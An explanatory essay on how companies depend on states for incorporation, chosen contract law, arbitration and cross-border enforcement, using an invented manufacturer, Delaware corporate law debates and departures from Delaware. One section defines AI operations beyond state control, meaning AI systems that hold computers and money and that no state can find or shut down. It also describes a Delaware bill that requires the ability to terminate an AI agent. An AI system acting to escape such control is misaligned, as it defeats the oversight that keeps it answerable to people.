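# How companies depend on states for incorporation, contract law and enforcement, and what an AI operation outside state control would lose

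## How one company uses several legal systems at once

A company is a legal person: the law treats it, as it treats a human being, as able to own property, make contracts, and bring and answer lawsuits in its own name. It gains that status through incorporation, the act by which a state registers it. There is no world register of companies, and no world court has officers who can collect a debt. A company that trades abroad therefore pieces together what it needs from several states. One gives it its existence, another supplies the rules for reading its contracts, and when a foreign customer does not pay, the company depends on the officials of whatever country holds the customer's property. ("State" here covers both countries, such as Brazil, and members of a federation with their own private law, such as Delaware.)

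In *The Code of Capital*, Columbia law professor Katharina Pistor (2019) asks how capitalism can be global without a global state or global law. She answers that one country's law could in theory support it, so long as all other countries recognised and enforced that law. In practice, she argues, global capitalism relies mainly on the laws of England and New York State, with treaties filling some of the gaps. Her main evidence comes from finance, where the assets are themselves legal claims, but a firm that makes physical goods relies on the same arrangement.

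### An invented manufacturer

Calder Machines, Inc. is a hypothetical maker of packaging machines whose directors and engineers work in Houston, Texas. It is incorporated in Delaware, where it has no employees or customers. It has agreed to sell $4 million worth of machines to a food company in São Paulo, Brazil.

The sales contract names New York law as its governing law, which determines what the contract means and whether someone has broken it. The contract also excludes the United Nations convention on sales of goods, which would otherwise apply between an American seller and a Brazilian buyer. Disputes go to arbitration, in which private judges the parties have agreed to use make a binding decision, called an award. The arbitration has its seat in London, so English courts supervise it and can set aside the award. Calder also owns a factory in Morocco. The United States and Morocco have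 an investment treaty, which lets investors from one state bring claims against the other state before an international tribunal.

Calder gets five services from these places: legal personality, a known contract law, a neutral forum for disputes, the seizure of a debtor's property, and protection against the state where its factory is located.

### What each service costs and who supplies it

Calder's **legal personality** comes from Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, anyone, wherever they live, may form a corporation by filing a certificate. The corporation lasts indefinitely unless its certificate sets an end date, and it can take part in court cases and arbitrations under its own name. In *Capital's global rule*, Pistor describes how this separates the company's property from its shareholders' property. A shareholder's personal creditors cannot seize Calder's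 machines (entity shielding), and Calder's creditors cannot collect from the shareholder's other property (limited liability).

Staying incorporated in Delaware costs most firms little money. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Corporate Annual Report and Franchise Tax Payments* lists a $50 fee for the yearly report and a franchise tax of $175 to $200,000, or $250,000 for the largest filers. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a firm that sells compliance services, explains that a company pays the tax for the right to exist as a Delaware corporation and owes it even if it earns nothing there. Calder must also follow Delaware's rules on corporate governance. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company's owners and managers, so a Houston shareholder who accuses a Houston director of disloyalty has to argue from Delaware law.

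A company can get **a known contract law** from New York. Section 5-1401 of the state's General Obligations Law, reproduced in Justia's *Choice of Law* (2021), lets the parties to a transaction of at least $250,000 choose New York law even if the deal has no reasonable relation to the state. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Anti-Comity and N.Y. General Obligations Law 5-1401* describes a case in which the court applied New York law under this statute, even though it found that Louisiana had a materially greater interest in the matter and that New York law would conflict with a fundamental Louisiana policy. The court would have applied Louisiana law under the ordinary common-law test, but the statute had displaced that test.

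Calder can therefore use New York law in its contract even though its machines travel from Texas to São Paulo without passing near New York. The state charges nothing for this, but Calder accepts the meaning that New York judges have already given to words like those in its contract, including interpretations that hurt it. It also pays lawyers who know those interpretations.

Private arbitrators working under an English statute provide **a neutral forum**. Calder does not want to argue its case in the buyer's home courts, and the buyer has the same worry about Texas. Wolters Kluwer's *Brazilian STJ Reaffirms Its Pro-Enforcement Stance Toward Foreign Arbitral Awards* describes an actual dispute with the same structure, though much smaller. Prodigy Finance, an Irish lender, had made two loans to a Brazilian for an executive business degree in the United States. English law governed both loans,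 and the contracts provided for arbitration in London. The borrower defaulted, did not answer the emails and courier packages announcing the proceedings, and did not pay his share of the arbitration fees. The sole arbitrator went ahead without him and ordered him to pay the principal, interest and costs.

That case also shows the drawbacks of arbitration. Each side pays towards the arbitrators' fees and gives up arguing the merits in the ordinary courts, and a party that doesn't take part can still lose. The borrower later complained that he had no real access to justice because defending himself in Britain would have been too expensive. A Brazilian judge rejected the argument, partly because the borrower had signed the contracts voluntarily.

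Only Brazilian courts can order **the seizure of a debtor's property** in Brazil, whatever the contract says. Suppose the São Paulo buyer keeps the machines but stops paying, and Calder wins its arbitration in London. The award establishes that the buyer owes money, but the arbitrators have no bailiffs, and English bailiffs cannot work in São Paulo. Daily Jus' *Enforcement of Arbitral Awards in Brazil* (2024) explains that the Superior Court of Justice, a national court in Brasília, must recognise the award before a federal court may enforce it. Brazil is bound to accept such awards under the New York Convention, a treaty most states have joined.

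Prodigy Finance took this route. A judge of the Superior Court of Justice recognised its awards in January 2025, and a panel of the court upheld the decision that March. The court examined formal points, chiefly whether the borrower had received proper notice under English arbitration law, and did not reconsider what he owed. Calder could expect similar treatment, so the Brazilian court would not have to interpret New York law on packaging machines. But the borrower appealed on constitutional grounds to Brazil's Federal Supreme Court, and the lender could not seize his assets until after that ruling and a further case before a federal court.

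Once Brazil recognizes a foreign award, the foreign creditor is in the same position as a Brazilian one. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025) describes how a creditor can use the commercial registry to find out what a debtor owns and register an attachment over its shares. In return, Calder submits to Brazilian procedure and delays, and to Brazil's right to refuse an award that offends its public policy.

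**Protection against the state where the factory stands** comes from the treaty. If Morocco took the factory, a contract with a buyer in São Paulo would not help, and Calder might doubt that Moroccan judges would rule against their own government. The International Trade Administration's *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, a guide from the US Commerce Department, lists about forty countries with such a treaty in force. Morocco's dates from 1991. Brazil is not on the list, so a Calder factory in São Paulo would not have this protection.

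Treaties of this kind allow a state to take an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt and adequate compensation. They also let the investor move its profits out of the country and take disputes to binding international arbitration without first using the local courts or asking for the government's consent. Calder pays no fee for this protection and qualifies because its registration in Delaware makes it an American company. But if it takes a dispute to Moroccan courts, it permanently loses the right to arbitrate it. The factory also remains subject to Moroccan law. Pistor points out that states have largely let companies and contracting parties choose their law, while most still apply their own law to property on their territory.

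### Chosen law and territorial force

Calder could choose Delaware, New York and London, but any seizure had to take place in Brazil, where the buyer's property already was. A state can let its law apply to people and things far outside its borders, but it can use force only on those inside them.

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court for disputes between states, said that a state has wide discretion to apply its laws, and the jurisdiction of its courts, to persons, property and acts abroad. But unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, concerned the French steamer *Lotus*, which had collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, in 1926. Eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested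 and prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over what a Frenchman did on a French ship at sea, but the court ruled for Turkey.

The Turkish code in the case made the same division. It covered certain crimes by foreigners abroad, but only if Turkey arrested the offender in Turkey. Turkey could arrest Demons because his ship had come into port.

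The judges in the *Lotus* case split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided it. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much discretion states have to legislate for events abroad. The ban on using force in another state's territory has been disputed much less. The New York Convention leaves that ban intact, because it obliges Brazil to act through its own courts and gives English officers no power there.

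A state can often get control of property abroad by compelling people within its borders to hand it over. A Texas judge cannot empty a bank account in Morocco, but the judge can order Calder's managers in Houston to bring the money back and jail them if they refuse.

A company can choose the law of a distant state only if the other states where it operates accept that choice. Pistor recalls that many countries once required a foreign business to form a new company under their own law before they would treat it as a separate legal person. Most now recognize a company regardless of where its founders registered it. If Brazil went back to the older rule, Calder's Delaware certificate would remain valid but would be of little use in São Paulo.

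This acceptance allows a firm to have its legal home in a place where it does nothing else. Delaware had 2,287,728 registered entities in 2025, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. MarketBeat gives the state's population as 1,051,917, so registered entities outnumber residents by more than two to one. The division collected about $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it from taxes and fees on business entities.

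Delaware gives Calder its corporate status and can withdraw it by changing an entry in its own register, without needing police in Houston. Seizing assets in Brazil, by contrast, requires an official with power over the particular warehouse or bank account.

### AI-run companies and AI operations beyond state control

If Calder's shareholders replaced its human managers with AI systems that set prices, signed contracts and chose suppliers, Calder would become an AI-run company, meaning a registered company in which AI systems make the business decisions. It is debatable how much of this, if any, present law allows. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay, co-written by John Nay, that found nothing in the law of several states that clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company. Nay runs the company Norm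 Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's company register.

The two were presenting a plan for a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company. A draft bill of June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would have an AI agent manage such a company, at first within a supervised trial. As a Delaware corporation, Calder could apply to set one up. The draft keeps people and places within the state's reach at several points:

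- The company has exactly one owner, either a human being or an entity formed in Delaware.
- It must have a registered agent, a business that accepts court papers on its behalf, with a staffed office in Delaware.
- The applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent.
- The Secretary of State, or a deputy, may order the company dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the law or strayed outside the approved activity.

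An AI operation beyond state control has no equivalent to this use of several legal systems. The term means AI systems that hold computers and money and deal with others, but that no state, or person answerable to a state, can direct or stop. The computers are still on some state's territory, but that state may lack control in practice because it can't find them or can't shut down every copy of the software they run.

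Registration alone does not determine whether an AI system is under state control. An unregistered AI agent that trades for a man in Houston is under state control if he can switch it off, because a court can order him to do so. An AI-run company still on Delaware's register would be outside state control if its owner could no longer shut down its agent and the state could not stop the company either.

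Calder gets its five services as a firm that states can find, with an address for court papers, managers whom a judge can jail, and a factory that cannot move. Which of those services would an AI operation beyond state control lose, and how much would each loss matter?

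## What incorporation gives a company

Calder needs legal personality before it can use any of the other four services, because a contract or an award has to belong to someone. Founders can get legal personality in a day.

### From filing to good standing

Calder's founder sent Delaware a short certificate with the company's name, its purpose ("any lawful act" is enough), the number of shares it could issue, and the name and address of a registered agent. The company existed from the filing date. Its bylaws, the internal rules on meetings and officers, stayed in Houston because the state does not collect them. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the division only records filings. Anyone disputing who controls a company has to go to court.

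The registered agent accepts service of process, the formal delivery of papers that start a lawsuit, at its Delaware office. It also receives the state's tax notices and keeps a record of whom to contact at the company. A business with premises in Delaware may act as its own agent, but Calder has no premises there, so it hires an agent. A creditor who wants to sue therefore always knows where to deliver the papers, and if Calder ignores them, a court can rule in its absence.

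Calder pays its franchise tax and files a report listing its directors' names and addresses by March 1 each year. A Delaware LLC (a limited liability company, governed mostly by its members' own agreement) files no report and pays a flat $300. A company that has kept up with its payments and filings can get a certificate of good standing, in which the Secretary of State confirms that it exists and is up to date. Banks commonly ask for one before lending. Anyone can look up a company and its agent on the state's website for free, or buy a status check from the Delaware Division of Corporations for $10, but neither replaces the certificate.

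As a legal person, Calder can also borrow in its own name. English and American businesses did not always have such powers. Bayern (2021) explains in *Business Law Beyond Business* that partners in a traditional partnership held the property for one another and all had to join a lawsuit by name. If three Houston engineers had run Calder that way, the São Paulo contract would have bound them personally, and one engineer's death would have dissolved the partnership. Because Calder is a corporation, a dead shareholder's heirs inherit shares, and the company still owns its factory and owes its debts.

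### Dividing property among creditors

In the best-known account of why this matters, *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the law of companies, partnerships and trusts does one thing that people could not practically arrange for themselves: it divides property into separate pools and sets which creditors are paid first from each. They call this asset partitioning. It includes entity shielding and limited liability, and they consider entity shielding much more important.

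Suppose a woman owns only a hotel and a shipping business. The hotel has assets of 100 and owes its lender 80. After a recent loss, the shipping business has assets of 30 and owes a different lender 150.

If she runs both in her own name, she owes 230 in total and has 130 to pay it. Each lender recovers the same share, about 57%. The hotel's lender gets about 45, although the hotel's assets alone could have repaid it in full.

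If each business is a separate company, the hotel's lender gets its 80 and the shipping lender gets the 30 left in the shipping company. Limited liability lets the owner keep the remaining 20 in the hotel. With entity shielding alone, the hotel's lender would still be paid first, but the shipping lender could then pursue the owner personally and take the 20.

| Arrangement | Hotel's lender (owed 80) | Shipping lender (owed 150) | Owner |
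|---|---|---|---|
| No separate companies | about 45 | about 85 | 0 |
| Entity shielding only | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Entity shielding and limited liability | 80 | 30 | 20 |

Each row adds up to 130, so once the loss has happened, partitioning only moves money from one person to another. The gain that Hansmann and Kraakman describe comes earlier, when the lenders set their terms. A linen supplier can judge whether a hotel will pay its bills but probably knows little about shipping. If the hotel and the ships belong to separate companies, the supplier can ignore the ships and offer better terms. The shipping lender knows it cannot count on the hotel and charges accordingly.

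Partitioning also has drawbacks. A small pool of assets runs out sooner than a large one, so separate companies go bankrupt more often. The owner may also be tempted to drain a failing company to benefit a healthy one.

A later paper, *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006), distinguishes three degrees of entity shielding. Under the weak form, found in modern American partnerships, the firm's creditors are paid first, but an owner's personal creditors can still force a sale of the firm's assets. The strong form, found in corporations, also prevents that forced sale. If the hotel's owner held only a tenth of its shares, her personal creditors could take those shares but not force a sale of the beds. Charities and some trusts have complete shielding, under which personal creditors have no claim on the property.

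The strong form matters most when a business has many owners. Without it, any of a thousand shareholders could bring down a profitable company by going bankrupt, and every lender would have to keep track of the finances of all thousand.

### Why contracts are not enough

Hansmann and Kraakman think it would be practically impossible for the hotel's owner to create entity shielding by contract alone, without company law. By default, everyone she owes has an equal claim on everything she owns. She can promise the hotel's lender that it will be paid first, but the promise binds only her. For the promise to work, the shipping lender, her credit card company and every future creditor would have to agree to wait behind the hotel's lender.

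Negotiating all those agreements would be expensive, but the larger problem is that nobody could trust her to do it. A creditor who gives up its claim on the hotel will want a higher interest rate, so she gains by leaving the clause out, especially when she is close to insolvency and badly needs a loan. The hotel's lender could sue her for breaking her promise, but by then she would have no money, and the lender would have no claim against a creditor who never agreed to the clause.

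Hansmann and colleagues point out that the incentive gets worse with several owners, because each would bear the whole cost of more expensive personal credit but share the benefit of the firm's cheaper credit with the others. Entity law avoids the problem by changing personal creditors' rights without their consent.

Limited liability is easier to create because the people who must agree are already dealing with the business. The shipping business could put a clause in its loan agreement limiting the lender's claims to the ships. English firms put such clauses in their contracts and added "Limited" to their names before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855. In 1852 a court upheld one of these clauses in a contract with a creditor. Two years later another court held that a clause in a firm's founding deed did not bind creditors, even those who knew about it.

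A company's owners cannot use contracts to limit their liability to people who have no contract with the company. If the company's ship spills oil on a beach, only law can stop the hotels there from pursuing its owners' personal property. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that the law should protect owners in such cases, because owners can then leave strangers to bear the cost of accidents.

### Objections

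Ricks's *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) objects that companies can undo entity shielding by contract. Suppose the hotel company had guaranteed the shipping company's debt. If the shipping lender can claim its full 150 from each company, as creditors with guarantees generally may, the hotel company faces claims of 230 with only 100 to pay them. The hotel's lender then gets about 35, less than it would have received with no separate companies. Such guarantees are common within corporate groups. Casey's *The New Corporate Web* (2015) describes Kodak's bankruptcy, in which sixteen companies had each guaranteed the others' secured debt.

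A lender must therefore check that no such guarantee exists, and Ricks argues that this is no easier in principle than checking that an owner has obtained all the agreements she promised. That seems right for a company with one owner, who can sign for everyone. When a company has many owners, each has a reason to stop the others from pledging its property for their own debts.

Ricks accepts this, but thinks it shows that organizational law has a second function at least as important as the first. When people put property into a company, they give up their individual rights to it. Someone who contributed a machine to Calder cannot take it home after a quarrel. If the co-owners had only a contract and one of them left with the machine, the others could usually recover only money, whereas company law keeps the machine in the company.

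Earlier scholars had argued that corporations mattered historically because they stopped owners from withdrawing their investments. Hansmann and colleagues replied in 2006 that business partners have long made enforceable promises not to withdraw, so the law's contribution is a matter of degree. They conceded that courts have sometimes limited how long they would enforce such promises, and that damages may be too small to deter a partner from leaving. On either view, a large business with many owners would struggle to keep its property together by contract alone.

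*The Common Law Corporation* (Morley, 2016) raises a historical objection. For centuries, English and American businesses got much of what incorporation offers by using a trust, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of others. A trust needed no public filing. When Britain first made incorporation generally available in 1844, only four of the 882 existing large business trusts chose to incorporate.

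That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because incorporation under the 1844 law did not yet bring limited liability, so these firms gave up less by declining it than they would today. *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism* (2025) also disputes how well the trusts worked. It reports that English courts consistently treated the shareholders of such businesses as partners liable to creditors, and that the businesses had difficulty suing without a legal person to sue for them.

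Even if Morley is right about the trusts, they depended on law. Trust law prevented the trustee's personal creditors from taking the trust property, which contract alone would not have done, so Hansmann and Kraakman count it as organizational law. But the history suggests that a business can get entity shielding without registering publicly, if judges enforce the separation.

### Which state's rules govern the company

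The internal affairs doctrine applies Delaware's rules to how Calder's shareholders elect directors, what duties its directors owe, and when it may pay dividends. The usual justification, which the US Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that a corporation might otherwise face conflicting demands from different states. For example, if one state required cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all her votes behind one candidate for director, and another prohibited it, Calder could not hold an election that complied with both.

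The doctrine does not cover the company's dealings with outsiders. Texas and federal employment law protect Calder's workers in Houston. If one of Calder's trucks hits a pedestrian in Dallas, Texas law determines whether the company must pay.

Some states have also tried to regulate the internal matters of companies incorporated elsewhere. A California statute applies several of the state's rules, including cumulative voting, to certain of these companies if they do most of their business in California and Californians hold most of their voting shares. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor in a Delaware corporation relied on that statute to demand a separate shareholder vote on a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law and rejected the demand, though a California court might have decided differently.

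Much of continental Europe once used a different test, the "real seat" rule, under which a company had to follow the law of the country from which its managers ran it. If a company was registered elsewhere but run from Germany, Germany might not recognize it as a legal person. It then could not sue there, and its owners might be liable for its debts.

The EU's Court of Justice cut this rule back in three cases about freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state:

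- In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in England, where it never traded, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The court ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register its branch.
- *Überseering* (2002) concerned a Dutch company that sued over defective building work in Germany. German courts held that it had moved its headquarters to Germany and therefore could not sue. The Court of Justice required Germany to recognise it as a legal person.
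- In *Inspire Art* (2003), the court stopped the Netherlands from imposing its own minimum capital rules on an English company that did business only in the Netherlands.

The court left states free to act against fraud in particular cases, and it has let each state decide what ties a company must keep with that state to remain a company under its law. The protection also depends on where the company was incorporated. In 2021, after Britain left the EU, a Munich appeal court applied the real seat rule to an English company run from Germany. The company was still on the English register, but that was no longer enough to make it a company under German law. Delaware companies run from Germany have generally kept their status there because of a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States.

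### What the state can take back

If Calder misses its March deadline, it owes a $200 penalty, plus interest of 1.5% a month on the unpaid tax. It also loses its good standing, which can delay a loan or a sale. The Delaware Division of Corporations warns that tax continues to accrue after a company stops doing business, until it files a document that formally ends its existence.

After a year of unpaid franchise tax, Calder's charter becomes void under Delaware's corporation statute. A company can lose its charter sooner if its registered agent resigns and it does not appoint another within 30 days. Lawyers generally call this administrative dissolution, because no judge has to find that the company did anything wrong. The company can usually reverse it by filing for revival and paying what it owes, and the statute then treats the contracts it made in the meantime as valid.

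Dissolution by a court is rarer. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers. Owners can also go to court over some deadlocks, such as when two companies each own half of a joint venture and cannot agree whether to end it. A dissolved corporation normally continues for three years to settle its affairs.

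A court can also leave the company in existence but disregard its separateness from its owners so that a particular creditor can collect from them, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts usually look for an owner who treated the company's money as her own or left the company with far too little money, together with fraud or a similar injustice. The company's inability to pay is not enough on its own.

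Suppose the shipping company's owner pays its last 30 to herself and tells the lender that the company still has the money. A court could order her to return it. If the court also pierced the veil, the lender could go after her other property, including her 20 in the hotel.

Hansmann and Squire (2016), in *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, argue that courts should distinguish the boundary between a business and its outside investors from the boundaries between companies in the same group, because boundaries within a group bring fewer benefits and often have greater drawbacks. Hansmann and Squire add that if a group has already given some creditors guarantees that cut across its internal boundaries, a court has more reason to disregard those boundaries for the other creditors too.

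Entity shielding can fail in a similar way. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela* (2021), the Court of Chancery accepted that an owner's creditors may sometimes reach the company's assets, which lawyers call reverse veil piercing. The court limited this to exceptional cases and required judges to consider the harm to the company's innocent creditors, such as the hotel's lender with its claim to 80.

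## Why most large US companies stay incorporated in Delaware

Like most large American companies, Calder is incorporated in Delaware and pays a yearly tax to stay there. Its founder could have registered it in Texas, where its managers work. Every American state offers entity shielding and limited liability, and under the internal affairs doctrine Calder can take its corporate law from any of them.

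### What Delaware offers

The Court of Chancery hears disputes inside Delaware companies over questions such as whether a director acted disloyally or whether a merger vote was valid. It dates from 1792 and follows the English courts of equity, so a judge decides without a jury and can order people to take specific actions as well as pay money. The governor appoints its judges for twelve-year terms, usually choosing lawyers who have spent their careers on company law. Appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court. In an urgent case, such as a contested takeover, both courts can rule within weeks.

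Chancery judges, unlike juries, explain their decisions, and over the decades their opinions have become a large stock of precedent. If Calder's biggest shareholder, who has 40% of the votes, offers to sell the company a warehouse, the directors will want to approve the purchase in a way that no court will later undo. In Delaware, their lawyer can probably find a decided case with similar facts. *DExit One Year Later*, by the law firm Foley, puts Delaware's case law decades ahead of that of Texas and Nevada. Some of the firm's partners helped write Texas's new corporate statute, so it has little reason to favor Delaware.

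The legislature also amends the corporation statute every year, usually from drafts by a state bar committee. The Delaware Division of Corporations will review a filing in advance and can process almost any filing in as little as 30 minutes.

Delaware has a strong financial reason to maintain all this. The Delaware Department of Finance's *FY26 June Monthly Report* (2026) shows that the corporate franchise tax brought in $1.33 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2026. After refunds, that was 18.6% of the state's general revenue. Including the flat taxes on LLCs and partnerships raises the share to 26.6%, and adding filing fees brings it to just under 30%.

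*Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) gives a higher figure, with the business of registering companies supporting more than a third of the state's operating budget. That figure probably includes unclaimed property, such as uncashed dividend cheques, which the state of incorporation can take when nobody knows the owner's address. Adding unclaimed property brings the share to about 35%.

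Delaware is becoming more dependent on its taxes on corporations, LLCs and partnerships. The state's official forecasters, DEFAC (2026), expect these taxes to supply about 28% of revenue in fiscal 2027.

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in 1985 that Delaware's dependence on revenue from incorporations is part of what it offers companies. Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a column by Justin Fox, quotes her view that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers". A company that incorporates in Delaware is exposed to the legislature's decisions for decades. A promise to treat companies well would not bind later legislators, but the state's need for revenue gives them a reason to do so. As a further safeguard, Delaware's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to change the corporation law.

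### Three explanations for Delaware's lead

Romano's argument doesn't settle whom Delaware is trying to please. William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, thought it was managers. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), he argued that managers in practice decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees will relax the rules that protect shareholders from managers. He called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

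Ralph Winter of Yale replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Suppose Delaware law let Calder's managers divert a twentieth of its profits to themselves. Investors would pay about a twentieth less for its shares, and Calder would raise money on worse terms than a rival from a stricter state. The low share price would also attract a bidder, who could buy the company, dismiss the managers and reincorporate it elsewhere. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to incorporate in a state whose law investors like.

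The two disagree about how much managers suffer in the markets for a bad choice. As Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard pointed out in 1992, Winter's argument is weakest on takeovers, because state law determines how easily managers can block a hostile bid. Managers have less to fear from a low share price when the law makes blocking easy.

In *Corporations, Corporate Law, and Networks of Contracts* (1995), Michael Klausner compared corporate law to a telephone network, which becomes more useful to each user as others join. If thousands of companies use Delaware law, courts will keep settling questions in their lawsuits that a new company may face later. Lawyers everywhere learn that law, and investors don't have to study an unfamiliar one before they buy shares. A new company may therefore sensibly choose Delaware even if another state has a better statute.

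New Jersey's history gives Klausner some support. It was the leading state for large companies until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson pushed through strict antitrust laws and companies began moving to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of those laws within a few years but never regained its lead. But its decline also shows that a leading state can lose its position if it upsets enough companies.

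### What share values show

Investors should value Delaware companies at least as highly as similar companies elsewhere if Winter is right, and less highly if Cary is right.

In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines compared the Tobin's Q (market value divided by the cost of replacing assets) of about 4,500 exchange-listed US companies between 1981 and 1996. After he controlled for differences such as size, industry and profitability, Delaware companies were worth up to 5% more than those incorporated elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, and Daines suggested that Delaware law raised their value by making them easier to buy.

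Guhan Subramanian extended the analysis to 2002 in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004). He found the premium only among small companies, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

Subramanian detected no gain in value from Delaware incorporation among larger companies, which matter most to the economy. This weakens Winter's case, but it doesn't support Cary's, because the larger Delaware companies were not worth less either. The result fits better with Klausner's explanation, or with the possibility that state laws had become so similar that the choice mattered little. None of these comparisons cleanly isolates the effect of Delaware incorporation, because companies choose their own state, and those that choose Delaware may differ in ways the data do not record.

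### The Tesla case and Senate Bill 21

A better test began in January 2024, when the Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $56 billion. Tesla, the carmaker he runs, was then a Delaware corporation. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick did not, because she found that Musk, with about 22% of the votes and close ties to the directors who set his pay, had controlled Tesla in this transaction. The defendants therefore had to prove that the package was entirely fair. Tesla's shareholders had approved it in 2018, but McCormick gave their vote little weight because the company had described some directors as independent when they were not. She found that the defendants had not proved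 the package was fair.

Three weeks later, in a case about the investment bank Moelis, the same court limited the power a company can give a shareholder by contract. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* reports that influential law firms complained that the ruling upset common practice, and that the legislature promptly overturned it.

Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware. Tesla moved to Texas on June 13, 2024, with 63% support according to *DExit Trends*, a tally kept by the economic consultancy Analysis Group. Tesla's shareholders also approved Musk's pay a second time, but McCormick ruled that December that the new vote could not make the old package valid.

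The legislature stepped in again with Senate Bill 21, introduced on February 17, 2025, and passed on March 25. Under the earlier case law, Calder's directors could be sure of the court's deference on buying the 40% shareholder's warehouse only if an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders both approved the purchase. Under the new statute, either approval is normally enough, although a controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders still needs both.

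Under the statute, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes generally does not count as a controller, so Musk's 22% would not have been enough. The statute also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which they often use to look for evidence before suing.

Senate Bill 21 did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Tesla case continued under the old law. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package and awarded Tesla one dollar. The justices differed on whether Musk and the directors had broken their duties, but they agreed that cancelling the package was the wrong remedy because it left him unpaid for six years of work that could not be returned to him.

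In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a shareholder then asked the same court to strike down Senate Bill 21. He argued that the legislature had taken away both the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to grant remedies and his own claim, which arose before the law changed. The court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). It said that Chancery still hears such claims, though under a different standard of review, and compared the bill to an older statute that lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. It also held that the legislature could apply the new standard to past transactions because lawmakers had clearly said they intended to.

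Romano's theory predicts that Delaware will move quickly when its customers threaten to leave, and this bill took five weeks. But the bill mainly helped managers and controlling shareholders, who can start a move to another state, at the expense of outside shareholders who might sue them. That seems to fit Cary's account better than Winter's. The bill's drafters would answer that clear rules save all shareholders the cost of needless lawsuits, and the Delaware Division of Corporations presents the bill as a balance between managers and investors.

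### How many companies are leaving

The press calls the departures "DExit". Whether they amount to much depends on what one counts.

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies incorporated in Delaware | | 62.5% (mid-2025) |
| Delaware's share of companies going public, by an investment bank's count | over 80% (2022–2024) | just under 62% (2025) |
| The same share among companies worth over $250 million | 77% (2025) | 87% (first half of 2026) |
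| Net moves of companies worth over $250 million | 11 lost (January 2024 to June 2025) | 27 lost (January 2024 to July 1, 2026) |
| New Delaware entities of all kinds | 289,810 (2024) | 334,461 (2025) |

The 62.5% figure comes from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote. Of the 4,297 companies it covered, 2,686 were incorporated in Delaware, and Maryland came second with 304. These companies chose their state long ago, so Delaware's share changes slowly. Even if all the large companies that have left Delaware since the start of 2024 were among the 2,686, they would make up only about 1% of that group.

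Companies going public give an earlier sign of change, though many chose their state years before. Delaware's share of these companies fell to just under 62% in 2025, while Nevada had nearly 17% and Texas just under 4%, according to figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey reported in *DExit* (Jenkins, 2026). Analysis Group put Delaware's share that year at 77%, and the state itself put it at nearly 70%. Analysis Group leaves out companies worth less than $250 million, foreign-incorporated companies and SPACs (shells that go public to merge with a private business). The gap between its figure and Houlihan Lokey's suggests that much of the drop was among smaller companies.

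Delaware's share of new listings recovered to 87% by number in the first half of 2026, but Delaware companies accounted for only 7% of the listings' total value, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public as a Texas corporation at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

The count of moves covers only companies that were already public. Jetley and Mulford found in *DExit* that Delaware had a net gain of four large companies in 2022 and 2023. Over the next eighteen months, 16 left and five arrived, a net loss of 11. Departures had reached 33 by July 1, 2026. Twelve of those companies left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada.

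Most new formations are small private businesses, and about 70% of all 2025 formations were LLCs. *The Challenge to Delaware's Preeminence in Business Formation and Domicile* gives a higher total for 2021, 336,407, although the 2025 total is sometimes described as a record. Verstein, who has assembled a near-complete record of American company formations, found about 30% more new Delaware corporations in 2025 than in 2024, while the national level stayed flat.

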